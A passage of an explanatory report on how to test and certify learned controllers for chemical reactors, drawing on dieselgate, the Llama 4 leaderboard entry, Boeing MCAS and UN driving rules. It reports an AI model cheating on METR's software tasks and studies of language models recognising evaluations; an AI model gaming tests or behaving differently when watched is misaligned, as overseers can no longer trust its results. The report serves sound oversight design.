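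Publishing scenarios after testing depends on keeping them secret until then. If a language-model agent's base model runs on its provider's servers, every test sends the scenarios to that provider. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a privacy test for agents that use computer screens, runs its hidden part only if the provider agrees not to keep the material or train on it. It also reports hidden and public scores separately, which makes a large gap easy to see. Secrecy can also be protected by technical means. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a private safety test on a Google model in which neither side had to show the other its questions or its model. An operator who can't get such protection should treat each scenario as no longer secret after one run.

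A public requirement only partly settles how to handle unlisted hazards. The supplier can fairly complain if the operator tests the policy on a kind of fault the requirement doesn't list, but real plants produce such faults, and a generator with published ranges never will. The reactor's certificate already provides a solution, because it requires the fallback to take over and make the reactor safe whenever conditions leave the operating envelope. The operator can therefore invent any fault, keep its nature secret, and test only whether the fallback meets that published requirement.

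## How can testers catch a controller that behaves differently under test?

Secret scenarios only help if the controller behaves in the plant as it did in the test. It may not, for several quite different reasons:

- The supplier submits a special version of the policy and sells plants another one.
- The software responds to signs of a test and controls the reactor more carefully when they are present.
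- Training has made the policy dependent on a flaw in the simulator or the scoring program.
- The supplier knows where the policy fails and draws the operating envelope so that the test never goes there.

Testers who find that a controller behaves differently under test shouldn't assume fraud. Training on published scenarios or unintentional simulator errors can cause similar differences. A policy can also exploit a simulator without anyone intending it, and a developer may have set a narrow operating envelope in good faith.

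### Volkswagen's diesel cars

The best-documented industrial case concerns car exhaust tests. A national authority has to approve a new car model before the manufacturer can sell it in the EU. According to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019), the emissions test introduced in 1990 ran on rollers in a laboratory, at a set temperature and humidity. It lasted 20 minutes and covered 11 km at an average of 34 km/h. The United States used a different cycle, also fixed. A fixed cycle makes results repeatable, but it also has a pattern that software can detect.

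Volkswagen's software detected the US federal emissions test from steering-wheel position, speed, running time and air pressure. These inputs "precisely track" the test, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. Steering-wheel position helps identify a test because the car is on rollers, where the wheels turn but nobody steers. The software switched the emission controls fully on during a test and cut them back in normal driving, when emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx) reached up to 40 times the standard, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

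The researchers exposed this by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could achieve low NOx emissions, using cars sold in America as the example, according to CAFEE (2019), the West Virginia University centre that did the work. The university's award was about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). The researchers put a portable analyser in three cars and drove them over five routes in California (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). The two with the worst emissions were Volkswagens (WVU Today, *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*, 2015).

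| Car | NOx on the laboratory cycle | NOx on the road |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Volkswagen with a NOx trap | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15–35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen with urea injection | 0.016 g/km, just over a third of the limit | 5–20 times the limit |
| Third car, with urea injection | No laboratory result | At or below the limit, but about 10 times over it on a hilly rural route |

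The first car therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory. Thompson and colleagues had checked all three cars for fault codes and started the road tests with warm engines, which normally emit less than cold ones. On a trip of almost 4,000 km, the second Volkswagen averaged six times the limit but met it while cruising at 120 km/h on flat roads.

The study showed a large gap but did not prove what caused it, and Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three cars. They published their report in May 2014, and Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall that December. Its engineers did not admit the truth to California's regulator until 3 September 2015, and the EPA issued its notice two weeks later. The software was in nearly half a million American cars, according to Yacobucci (2015) of the Congressional Research Service, and in 11 million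 worldwide.

### What Europe changed

European authorities then retested the diesel cars they had approved. Almost all the recent models exceeded the NOx limit on the road, some by more than ten times. The European Commission's research centre had reported such a gap in 2011, but it remained four years later.

The EU replaced the laboratory cycle with a longer and more varied one and added a road test, in which the car carries an analyser through town, country and motorway traffic. Manufacturers must now declare every strategy that changes how the emission controls work, and failing to declare one is itself a breach. The authorities that approved a model must also test cars already in service. Market surveillance authorities must test one vehicle for every 40,000 registered, at least a fifth of them for exhaust emissions. The European Court of Auditors calculated that this could mean as few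 as three cars a year in the Netherlands.

For new cars, the response has worked well. In *On-road vehicle emissions measurements show a significant reduction in black carbon*, Ježek Brecelj, Gregorič and colleagues (2025) followed cars on Slovenian roads and sampled their exhaust. Diesels approved under the road-test rules emitted 86% less NOx than the generation just before. *Detected or not* (Yang, Rushton and Tate, 2025) investigates whether the newest diesels emit too little for roadside sensors to measure reliably. Sweden's transport agency tested 79 cars in service in 2025 and two failed, one of them an extreme outlier that the agency is still investigating (Lindell, 2026, *In-Service Conformity Report 2025*). A year earlier, one of 55 had failed (Lindell, 2025, *In-Service Conformity Report 2024*).

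The response has done much less about the cars already sold. Most recalls only updated software, and when automobile clubs tested nine recalled cars, NOx had fallen by an average of 25%. ICCT's *10 years after Dieselgate* (2025) estimates that 16 million cars with suspicious emissions are still on the road, and that 11 million of them almost certainly contain a prohibited device. The law allows independent testing, but it has also been rare. The portable equipment costs about €80,000, and the Swedish agency recorded one such test in 2024 and none in 2025.

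### Failures just outside the envelope

The road test is limited too, since it doesn't cover temperatures below −7 °C or aggressive driving. The Court of Auditors warned that manufacturers might tune cars to the conditions it covers and leave emissions high outside them.

The Joint Research Centre's *European Market Surveillance of Pollutant Emissions from Internal Combustion Engine Vehicles* (2024) describes something close to this in cars. No car failed the standard laboratory or road tests in 2023, although one failed a durability test. But a diesel tested at high altitude switched off part of its NOx control, and some petrol cars emitted a lot of carbon monoxide under heavy load, supposedly to protect the engine. National authorities had checked these strategies and, in principle, approved them.

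In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that only an immediate risk of damage that creates a specific hazard during driving can justify a defeat device. According to ICCT's *Reassessment of excess NOx from European diesel cars*, some strategies that manufacturers had openly described were defeat devices by that standard. An exclusion can therefore be unacceptable even if the manufacturer discloses it.

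Suppose the supplier of the reactor's controller finds that its policy fails on deep flow dips when the reactant concentration is above 80% of the maximum. The supplier could retrain the policy. It could also declare the limit and have the fallback take over above 80%, which is honest and may be sensible. Or it could write an envelope that ends at 80%, call this "typical operation" and not disclose the failures.

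The buyer needs to know how much of the plant's operating time the envelope excludes. If a batch spends two of its ten hours above 80%, the policy can't run for a fifth of the time, and the fallback has to handle the hardest part of every batch. The exclusion also has to be enforceable. If concentration can't be measured directly, the plant may leave the envelope undetected.

An assessor can compare the envelope with a year of plant records, require the supplier to disclose every known failure, including those outside the envelope, and run some scenarios just beyond its boundary. This takes perhaps a day of work and some simulator time. Suppliers will object to tests in conditions they made no promises about, so the report should include these results without counting them towards the pass mark.

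### A special version for the leaderboard

In April 2025 Meta entered a model called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" in Chatbot Arena, where it ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (Digital Watch, *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*). Meta had tuned this model to appeal to human voters, and the version it released to the public behaved differently. When the Arena's operators scored the public version, it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (AINews).

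Meta had labelled its entry as experimental, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions. The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made the customisation clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). They also published more than 2,000 of the votes and changed their policy. The label was accurate, but readers of the leaderboard could not know that the ranked model differed from the one on offer.

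This also applies to learned controllers, where it would be harder to notice. Llama's users could try the public version and soon saw the difference, whereas a plant usually has one copy of its policy and nothing to compare it with. Suppliers also have a legitimate reason to install a different version, because they may tune the policy to each reactor. The certificate should therefore either cover the tuned policy or list exactly which parameters the supplier may change.

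### Scores that depend on cheating

METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules of the tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software, and its estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the rule-breaking attempts.

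| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
| --- | --- |
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR doesn't consider any of them robust, according to R&D World. Besides the cheating, measurement was difficult because only five of the suite's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more (The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*). The count of cheating attempts includes only those METR detected. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's unedited reasoning, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post before publication.

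Training a small neural network to move a cooling valve rewards anything that raises the score, so the network can learn to exploit flaws in the test without any intent to break rules. If the simulated valve moves instantly but the real one takes ten seconds, the policy may learn to hold the temperature with quick, tiny corrections that score very well in the simulator but arrive too late in the plant. The same error would affect an ordinary controller only by chance, whereas training steers a learned policy towards the actions that benefit from it most. Similarly, if the scoring rule ignores valve wear, a policy that wrecks the valve in a month can still get the top score.

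### Can a controller tell that it is in a test?

Language models can often tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, and people about 92%. Those models are now well over a year old. The study also measured only recognition, and a model that recognises a test may still behave as it would in real use.

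An agent at the reactor would have many clues that it was being tested, such as equipment names from published benchmarks, a shift log with no spelling mistakes, or an emergency every hour. A small policy that reads two numbers and has no memory would have far fewer. It might respond differently to the simulator's noise-free readings, but training in the simulator doesn't reward it for deliberately behaving worse in the plant. With such a policy, the more likely danger is that people write code to detect a test and change the controller's behavior, as they did at Volkswagen. That code could be in the ordinary software around the network, so testers have to examine the whole package.

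### Checks and what they cost

| Check | What it is best at finding | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sealed build: compare the hash of the installed software with that of the tested version | A substituted version | Minutes per check, but every patch and every change on site needs approval |
| Sample from production: copy the software from a working plant | A special version made for the test | A visit, and the plant's permission |
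| Unannounced variations of the test | Recognition of the test | A few hundred more runs, and arguments about fairness |
| Replay of plant logs through the tested version | A substituted version or an undeclared input | Storage, computing and access to confidential data |
| Second simulator, built by a separate team | Exploitation of the first simulator | Months of engineering |
| Comparison of behaviour in test and in service | Any large difference, whatever the cause | Little money, but possibly years of waiting |

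Comparing hashes would not have caught Volkswagen, because its test cars and customers' cars could run the same software. A plant also can't hash a base model that runs on a provider's servers, because the plant never has the file.

Replay can also miss a hidden switch. Engineers feed a past day's logged readings into the tested version and compare its valve positions with those in the log. A frozen policy without random outputs should match apart from tiny rounding differences. If it doesn't, the plant is running something else, or the software uses an input that nobody logged. But if a hidden switch relies only on logged inputs, the tested copy will switch in the same way and the valve positions will match.

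Testers can expose such a switch by varying the test without notice. In a car laboratory, a tester could turn the steering wheel. For the reactor, testers might run 300 flow dips in the published format and 300 equally difficult ones that start at an odd time and include the noise of a real thermometer. If the policy fails 3 of the first set and 30 of the second, chance can't plausibly explain the difference. The policy may be recognising the test or may just cope badly with noise, and either is reason enough to reject it.

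Testers can again use the old PID loop to check whether a second simulator is simply harder than the first. If the policy passes 300 of 300 dips in the first simulator and 255 in the second, while the loop passes 270 and 268, the policy probably depends on something peculiar to the first. This is the most expensive check, and it fails if the teams that build the simulators both copy the same wrong reaction data from one laboratory report. A small factory could reasonably reserve it for controllers whose failure could burst a vessel.

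The university's researchers found the Volkswagen gap by comparing the cars' behaviour in service with their test results. The EU now does something similar for fuel consumption. Fuels & Lubes' *Europe falling short on curbing car emissions, auditors warn* reports that the Commission has collected readings from meters built into new cars since 2022. A plant's control system already records the data engineers need for such a comparison. Suppose the test predicted a peak of 354 K for a 15% dip with the tank half full of reactant, and the peaks from similar dips normally differ by only about 1 K. If four such dips in the plant peak at around 358 K, the engineers should find out why, starting with ordinary explanations such as a fouled jacket. With a difference that large, the policy should hand over to the fallback until they have found the cause.

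### How many checks are enough?

Suppose a controller departs from its tested behaviour in 5% of independent checks. Testers would need 59 checks for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once (ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4, the same calculation as for failure-free runs). Three checks, which may be the Dutch minimum for cars, would give them only a 14% chance.

Volkswagen's software was active in nearly all normal driving, so one well-instrumented car was enough to expose it. The authorities had lacked a test the software couldn't recognise. Repeating the laboratory test 59 times would have found nothing, because the software recognised it every time. Similarly, a controller that behaves well whenever an inspector logs in will pass any number of announced inspections.

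The checks also have to be independent. Fifty-nine snapshots from one quiet afternoon provide little more information than one, because the temperature, the fouling and the operator hardly change. The reactor's engineers could choose random times over a year, covering every shift and the periods just before and just after cleaning, and add extra checks after each software update.

Fifty-nine clean checks are good evidence against frequent cheating but weak evidence of safety, because they are still consistent with a departure rate of almost 5%. If that rate applied to flow dips, 20 dips a year would produce one departure. If each departure overheated the reactor, there would be one excursion a year, five times the 0.2 that the certificate allows.

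### Penalties

Checks do little to deter a supplier that expects to keep its profits after being caught. In the United States, Volkswagen agreed to a civil penalty of $1.45 billion and a criminal fine of $2.8 billion, and had to refit most of the cars or take them off the market. By early 2019, no EU country had penalised a manufacturer for breaking the approval rules themselves. Some had used other laws, but the penalties varied widely. Volkswagen agreed to pay €1 billion in Germany, while the Dutch consumer authority fined it €450,000, the most that national law allowed. The European Commission can now impose fines of up to €30,000 per vehicle where national authorities have not.

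A fine deters cheating in proportion to the chance of detection. Suppose a supplier with 15 customers saves €200,000 by submitting a special version of its policy, and a contract sets a penalty of €30,000 per installed copy, or €450,000 in all. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected penalty is €45,000, so the supplier still profits from cheating. At 60%, the expected penalty rises to €270,000, which is more than the supplier saves. The buyer can raise the penalty or pay for more checks. A small factory has little power to raise the penalty, but several customers of the same supplier could share the cost of more checks.

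Heavy penalties can also encourage a supplier to hide an honest mistake. The European rules on emission strategies, which make concealment itself an offence, suggest a solution. A contract for the reactor's policy could similarly waive the fine if the supplier immediately reports a newly discovered failure to every affected plant, and reserve the full penalty for failures the supplier knew about and left out of the test.

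## Who should run the suite and certify the results?

People who gain nothing when a controller passes should run the tests and issue the certificates. Suppliers still have to take part, because they know most about how their controllers fail, and somebody has to pay for the work. The car, aircraft, medical device and computer hardware industries have several arrangements that a scheme for plant controllers could copy, and some that it should avoid.

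### Dividing the work

| Job | Who could do it | Who should stay out of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write the requirements | A standards committee for the common ones, and the plant's engineers for limits that come from its own hazard analysis | A supplier acting alone |
| Maintain the public scenarios and simulator | A university or public laboratory with permanent staff | A supplier with a controller under test |
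| Hold the secret scenarios | A few named people at a public laboratory | Anyone who sells, tunes or advises on controllers |
| Run the tests | An accredited laboratory, or the supplier with an outside witness | The team that trained the controller, if nobody is watching |
| Decide on certificates | A certification body | The people who ran the tests |
| Hear appeals | A panel with a process engineer and a statistician | Anyone involved in the decision |

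The secret scenarios need the strictest separation of roles. Suppose a laboratory holds them and also sells training courses to suppliers. Its staff know that the test contains many deep flow dips at high concentration, so they will naturally spend the course on those, even if they never show anyone a scenario file.

Testers who have worked with a supplier's engineers for three weeks may also find it hard to fail the supplier's controller. Someone who has seen only the test report should therefore decide whether to certify it.

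A small scheme can't afford six organisations. One public laboratory could maintain the scenarios, store the secret ones and run the tests, as long as another body decides whether to grant certificates and outsiders hear appeals. The plant's owner still has to decide whether the policy may control a particular reactor, and remains legally responsible for the hazard.

### Accreditation and notified bodies

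Most countries have an accreditation body, which checks the competence of laboratories and certifiers. Its assessors inspect an organisation, watch its staff at work and return periodically.

The standard for laboratories is ISO/IEC 17025, which requires a laboratory to show that its staff are competent and that it knows the uncertainty of its results. The laboratory also needs a rule for borderline cases. Suppose the reactor's test rig measures temperatures to within 0.5 K. If it records a peak of 364.8 K, the true peak may be above the 365 K limit, and the laboratory must have decided beforehand whether that counts as a pass.

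Laboratories also check each other by testing the same item. Three laboratories could run the reactor's old PID loop through the same 300 dips. If two report 30 failures and the third reports 45, the third has probably set up its rig wrongly.

ISO/IEC 17065 is the standard for bodies that certify products. Such a body may not design, make or sell the products it certifies, or advise their makers on them. The people who evaluate a product can't also decide whether to certify it, and appeals must be settled by people who took no part in the evaluation or the decision.

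Accreditation shows that an organisation works properly, but the test itself may still be poor. A laboratory that uses an official standard method only has to show that it can follow the method. If the suite's simulator calculates the wrong reaction rate at 370 K, every accredited laboratory will reproduce the error.

In the EU, a notified body is an assessor that a national government has approved for a particular law and reported to the European Commission. The manufacturer chooses and pays it. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while TÜV Rheinland, a notified body, certified its quality system. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty under the law of the time to make unannounced inspections or examine the implants. Medical-device law now requires unannounced inspections. A scheme for controllers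 should include them from the start, because a supplier can prepare its paperwork for an announced visit.

### Letting the manufacturer certify itself

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises employees of aircraft makers to approve much of a design on its behalf. In 2019 its acting head told the Senate that ending this delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion.

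Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, false readings from a single sensor caused a control function called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development. The FAA commissioned an international review, which found in October 2019 that the agency knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

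The House Transportation Committee's final report, from September 2020, blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. The safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS activation within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and had judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the authorised employees who replied said they had felt undue pressure.

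The supplier of the reactor's policy could reasonably run many of the tests, since it has the rig and the staff. But an outside certifier would have to approve the assumptions about how fast operators respond and see the failed tests as well as the passes. If the supplier changed the policy's valve range from 10–100% to 0–100%, the certifier would need to know before testing began. The supplier's testers would also need a way to contact the certifier without going through their managers. Congress took a similar view in December 2020, when it required the FAA to approve the individual manufacturer employees who act on the agency's behalf and banned manufacturers from interfering with their work.

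### Four working models

Euro NCAP is a European organisation that crash-tests new cars and awards them up to five stars. The UN's vehicle forum in Geneva writes rules that governments use to approve cars. MLCommons is a non-profit consortium that publishes benchmarks for AI hardware and software. AI-MATTERS is a network of testing facilities for AI and robots in manufacturing, with sites in eight EU countries.

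| | Euro NCAP | UN rules for automated driving | MLCommons | AI-MATTERS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who pays | Governments, motoring clubs, consumer groups and insurers, plus carmakers that sponsor tests | Mainly the manufacturer | Member companies | The EU, national governments and customers |
| Who decides | Euro NCAP | A national authority, or the manufacturer in the US | Working groups of members | Nobody, because it doesn't certify |
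| How the tests change | Published protocols, revised on a timetable | Amendments that governments vote on | Numbered rounds | Customer by customer |
| Main weakness | Carmakers can design for the published tests | Few fixed pass marks | Companies can enter only the tests that suit them | Funding for a limited period |

Euro NCAP influences car manufacturers because buyers look at its safety ratings. It has no power to ban a car, and one with no stars can still be legal to sell. Plant owners and insurers could start a similar scheme for autonomous controllers without waiting for a new law.

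Euro NCAP publishes its impact speeds, barriers and scoring rules in advance, so carmakers can design for safety before they build anything. But this also lets them design only for the test. In 2016 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars in America, took seven small SUVs that had earned its top mark in a driver's-side crash test and crashed them on the passenger's side. Only one would have earned the top mark on that side.

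In MLCommons' hardware benchmarks, companies run the tests on their own machines, and competitors review the results before publication. This costs little, and rivals have reason to look for mistakes. For its 2024 safety benchmark for chatbots, MLCommons published about 12,000 test prompts and kept roughly as many secret. Both practices would suit controllers, although reviewers shouldn't see secret scenarios that their own company hasn't yet been tested on.

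The AI-MATTERS project started in 2023 with about €60 million from the EU and national governments for five years. Small factories can use the project's robots and experts at a reduced price. But a suite that supports certificates needs an owner that will still exist when those certificates expire, and a five-year project may not last that long.

### Several kinds of evidence for driverless cars

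The UN forum adopted its rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, after a decade of preparation. WAM's *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a manufacturer must have an audited safety management system and show that its test tools, including simulators, are credible. It must then demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and road trials. After approval, it must monitor and report on the cars' performance, and each car must record safety data. *ADS* (2026), on the rule-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, lists an amendment proposed just before the vote that would make manufacturers document the limitations of every simulation toolchain.

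The drafters deliberately relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass marks, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. This makes sense for driving, because no fixed list of tests covers every road, and Volkswagen's software showed how easily a fixed test can be cheated. This approach also changes the work of the organisations that test cars for approval. ASAM's *Homologation and the Transforming Role of Technical Services* predicts that they will combine physical tests and road trials with extensive auditing.

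Without pass marks, two authorities can read the same safety case and reach different decisions. The rules require a car to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human, but Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, asks how anyone will measure that. It also warns that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" in the US, where manufacturers certify their own cars. It wants the regulator or independent experts to assess these cases. The forum is drafting guidance to make authorities' decisions more consistent (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document*, 2026).

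The version of the rules that leads to formal approvals, draft UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July gives countries six months to object, and the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, by the motoring federation FIA, describes the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework, not the "definitive validation" of the technology.

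A plant scheme could use this combination of audits, tests and monitoring and still keep numerical limits, such as a maximum failure rate of 1% for flow dips. A reactor operates in a much narrower range of conditions than a vehicle on the road, so engineers can list most of the conditions it has to handle.

### Proposals for certifying robots

*Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) calls for compulsory testing and certification of AI systems that act in the physical world, with industry-led standards until legislation is in place. Two drafts from Wybe Labs, a company based in Norway and the US, describe how certification might work for robots.

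In *ARC*, Eide and Holt (2026) argue that people too often treat a demonstration that a robot can do something as permission for it to do so. They propose three layers of checks. First, an AI laboratory or benchmark consortium tests the underlying model with ASIMOV-Agentic, a Google DeepMind benchmark for physical safety. An independent accredited body then assesses the whole robot under CRAB, which covers eight abilities, including planning, self-correction and respect for safety limits. Finally, under a scheme called LEA, the site's operator and a named person authorise one robot to do one class of task at one site.

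This last idea fits a reactor well. A plant could authorise policy 3.2 to set the cooling valve on reactor 2, but reactor 3 would need its own authorisation because its jacket and water supply are different.

LEA authorisations start as provisional. In Eide and Holt's example, a robot needs at least 400 supervised hours at the site, with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, before it can work more independently. A near miss suspends the authorisation automatically, and a serious injury revokes it.

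The limit allows one intervention in 400 hours. Even if a robot needed none in that time, a tester could conclude with 95% confidence only that its rate is below 0.75 interventions per 100 hours, three times the limit. Eide and Holt describe the thresholds as proposals that nobody has validated with data.

The second draft, *CRAB-H* (Eide and Holt, 2026), adapts the scheme to healthcare and starts from the task. For moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair, it sets a minimum score for each critical ability, and an excellent score for one can't make up for a failure in another. At least three independent evaluators judge the safety-critical abilities. The lower bound of the confidence interval for their agreement must be at least 0.80, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

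If the evaluators can't agree closely enough on an ability, the scheme doesn't certify it, and the robot has to work under restrictions such as human supervision. Suppose three evaluators disagree about whether a language-model agent explains a reactor's alarms well enough. The certificate would give no mark for explanations and require an operator to confirm each action. This is more honest than averaging the conflicting scores, but confirmation only helps if the operator has time to check.

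The required evidence is thin. A robot must detect every dangerous loss of balance, but the test requires only 15 simulated cases. Eide and Holt acknowledge that a robot that passes could still miss almost one in five, and they expect operators to keep collecting evidence once the robot is in use.

Neither draft has institutional backing. The ARC paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and no standards body has adopted CRAB or LEA. Eide and Holt leave open who may issue, suspend or revoke a credential. Wybe Labs developed both schemes and has a commercial interest in them. Its industrial version of CRAB is for warehouses, factories and assembly lines, so someone would have to write a separate version for chemical processes.

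### Who should pay?

If suppliers pay for their own tests, the cost falls on those who profit from the controllers, and the scheme needs no public money. But a laboratory that fails too many controllers may lose customers to a more lenient one.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, tested a way round this. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change the system for a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator assigned the auditors at random, a central fund paid them a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the changes were all made together, the experiment doesn't show how much the central fund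 contributed by itself.

Pooling also lets suppliers share costs fairly. Suppose the controller suite costs €600,000 a year to run. If 20 suppliers split this equally, each would pay €30,000, which could keep a small company out. A levy of €600 on each of 1,000 installed controllers would raise the same amount, but a supplier with five installations would pay €3,000 and one with 300 would pay €180,000.

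Large suppliers may object that they are paying for their competitors' tests, and may expect more influence in return. The fund's rules should therefore give these suppliers no say in the choice of laboratory. It seems best for the fund to pay for the scenarios, random checks and appeals, and for each supplier to pay a fixed fee for its own test to discourage careless submissions.

### Seats on the committee

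Vendors often do much of the work on standards. *Standards and Performance Metrics for On-Road Automated Vehicles* (Schlenoff, Kootbally and colleagues, 2024) reports that over 40% of the more than 600 people at a 2023 workshop on automated vehicles came from industry. Employees of Google, Microsoft, Qualcomm and ServiceNow helped write an MLCommons benchmark for AI agents (2025), along with researchers from universities and a US national laboratory. Two of the four people who created ADMITBench, Misra and colleagues' test of proposed plant actions, work for the company Refiant.

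A standards committee should include some vendors, because without them it could easily write requirements that no controller can meet or no rig can measure. If it has too many, though, it may avoid any test that their products fail. Under American rules for standards committees, no single interest group should normally hold more than a third of the seats when the subject is safety, which is a reasonable compromise. For the reactor, vendors could help write the requirement for flow dips and comment on the public simulator, but they should have no access to the secret scenarios and no vote on certificates.

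Small companies and plant workers rarely have time for committees, so the pool could pay their expenses. A neutral host also helps, and participants at the 2023 workshop wanted it to be NIST, the US standards institute that organised the workshop.

### Paywalls and private data

A full set of IEC 61508 costs well over a thousand Swiss francs. Standards bodies argue that sales pay for their staff and keep them independent of governments and large sponsors. But a worker or journalist who wants to know what requirements a certified controller had to meet may be unable to afford the standard. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in access to four harmonised standards, three on toy safety and one on nickel released from coated items, because such standards form part of EU law. A new controller suite could avoid the problem by using the pool to publish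 its requirements for free.

Plant data is harder to make public. Records of flow dips and near misses would make the scenarios much more realistic. The 2023 workshop called for open data sets for vehicles, but a chemical company has good reasons not to share its logs, which may reveal recipes, production volumes or evidence for a lawsuit.

The company could release summaries instead, such as the number of dips and their range of depths, without dates or product names. Or the laboratory could bring the sealed scenarios to the plant, which would run them on its own confidential simulator with a witness present and release only the temperature margins.

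Companies that do share data gain influence. China contributed test and operating data to the UN driving rules and led the drafting of their core contents, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). If one large chemical company supplied all the plant records for a controller suite, the scenarios would mostly describe that company's kind of plant.

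### Small factories and foreign certificates

A factory with one mixing tank can't pay for its own simulator, but many mixing tanks are alike. If a simulator costs €90,000 and 30 factories share it, each pays €3,000. Each factory would then measure its tank's cooling rate and valve speed to check that they fall within the ranges the simulator covers.

A simpler test for small firms would be cheaper still, but small vessels can also burst, so the scheme should keep the same failure limits for equal hazards. It should reduce paperwork for low-hazard plants, whatever the size of the company.

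Suppliers also want to avoid repeating the same tests in every country. The UN adopted its self-driving rules under two agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, a car approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The 1998 agreement, whose members include the US, Canada and China, has the same technical rules but no mutual recognition. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the American road-safety regulator NHTSA, says each country starts its own process for adopting all or part of them.

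The US is collecting comments on voluntary guidance until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, while Xinhua reports that China is preparing compulsory standards with more detailed requirements.

Mutual recognition avoids a lot of duplicated work, but it lets a manufacturer choose the most lenient authority. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Swiss delegate asked in January 2026 whether a paragraph on the powers of approval authorities also applied to countries that receive approved cars, and the British delegate answered that it applied only to the authority granting the approval. The other countries therefore have to trust that authority's judgement.

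For plant controllers, countries could recognise each other's test reports and leave the final decision to each site. A plant in Texas could accept a German laboratory's result for 300 flow dips, provided the laboratory used the same suite version and frozen policy. The plant would still have to check its own water temperature, fouling and trip.

### New scenarios from incidents

Plants that use certified controllers will discover hazards that nobody put in the suite. Suppose the fallback takes over at one reactor because the neighbouring unit's pump started twice within a few minutes and caused two dips in a row, while the scenario generator had only produced single dips. The suite's maintainers would rebuild the event in the simulator and check that the simulated temperatures match the recorded ones. They would then vary the depth of the dips and the gap between them, so that suppliers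 can't just train on that one event.

The maintainers will only hear about such events if people can report them safely. In American aviation, pilots and mechanics send reports of near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing the reports. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. A controller scheme could have a university collect reports in the same way.

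Reports also need to include the number of opportunities for a takeover. Consumer Reports makes the same point about driverless cars, whose crash totals are hard to interpret without the number of miles driven. Three takeovers in 60 dips would be alarming, but three in 6,000 would be well within the 1% limit. Each report should also state whether the reactor was inside its operating envelope and whether any equipment had failed.

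### Versions and retired scenarios

A certificate should name the versions of both the suite and the controller. In a suite version such as 2.1.3, the last digit could change when the maintainers correct a faulty scenario, the middle one when they add scenarios within the published ranges, and the first when they add a hazard or change a limit.

Old scenarios can stop being useful. Nvidia complains in The Robot Report that developers rarely update the tasks in most robot benchmarks, so every model soon scores over 90% and nobody can tell which is better. MLCommons regularly replaces older tests in its hardware benchmarks for this reason.

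If every controller now survives a 10% flow dip, that scenario no longer helps a buyer choose between them, but the next supplier's controller might still fail it. The maintainers of a certification suite should therefore drop the scenario from any ranking and keep it as a minimum requirement. They should retire a scenario completely only when it is faulty or the hazard no longer exists. They can replace a leaked scenario with a new one of the same kind.

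### Certificates from an older version

The Fiat Punto earned five stars from Euro NCAP in 2005. Fiat was still selling the model in 2017, when Euro NCAP tested it again and gave it zero stars. The rating fell because the tests had become much stricter, not because the car had become more dangerous. Euro NCAP therefore shows the year of each rating and marks old ones as expired.

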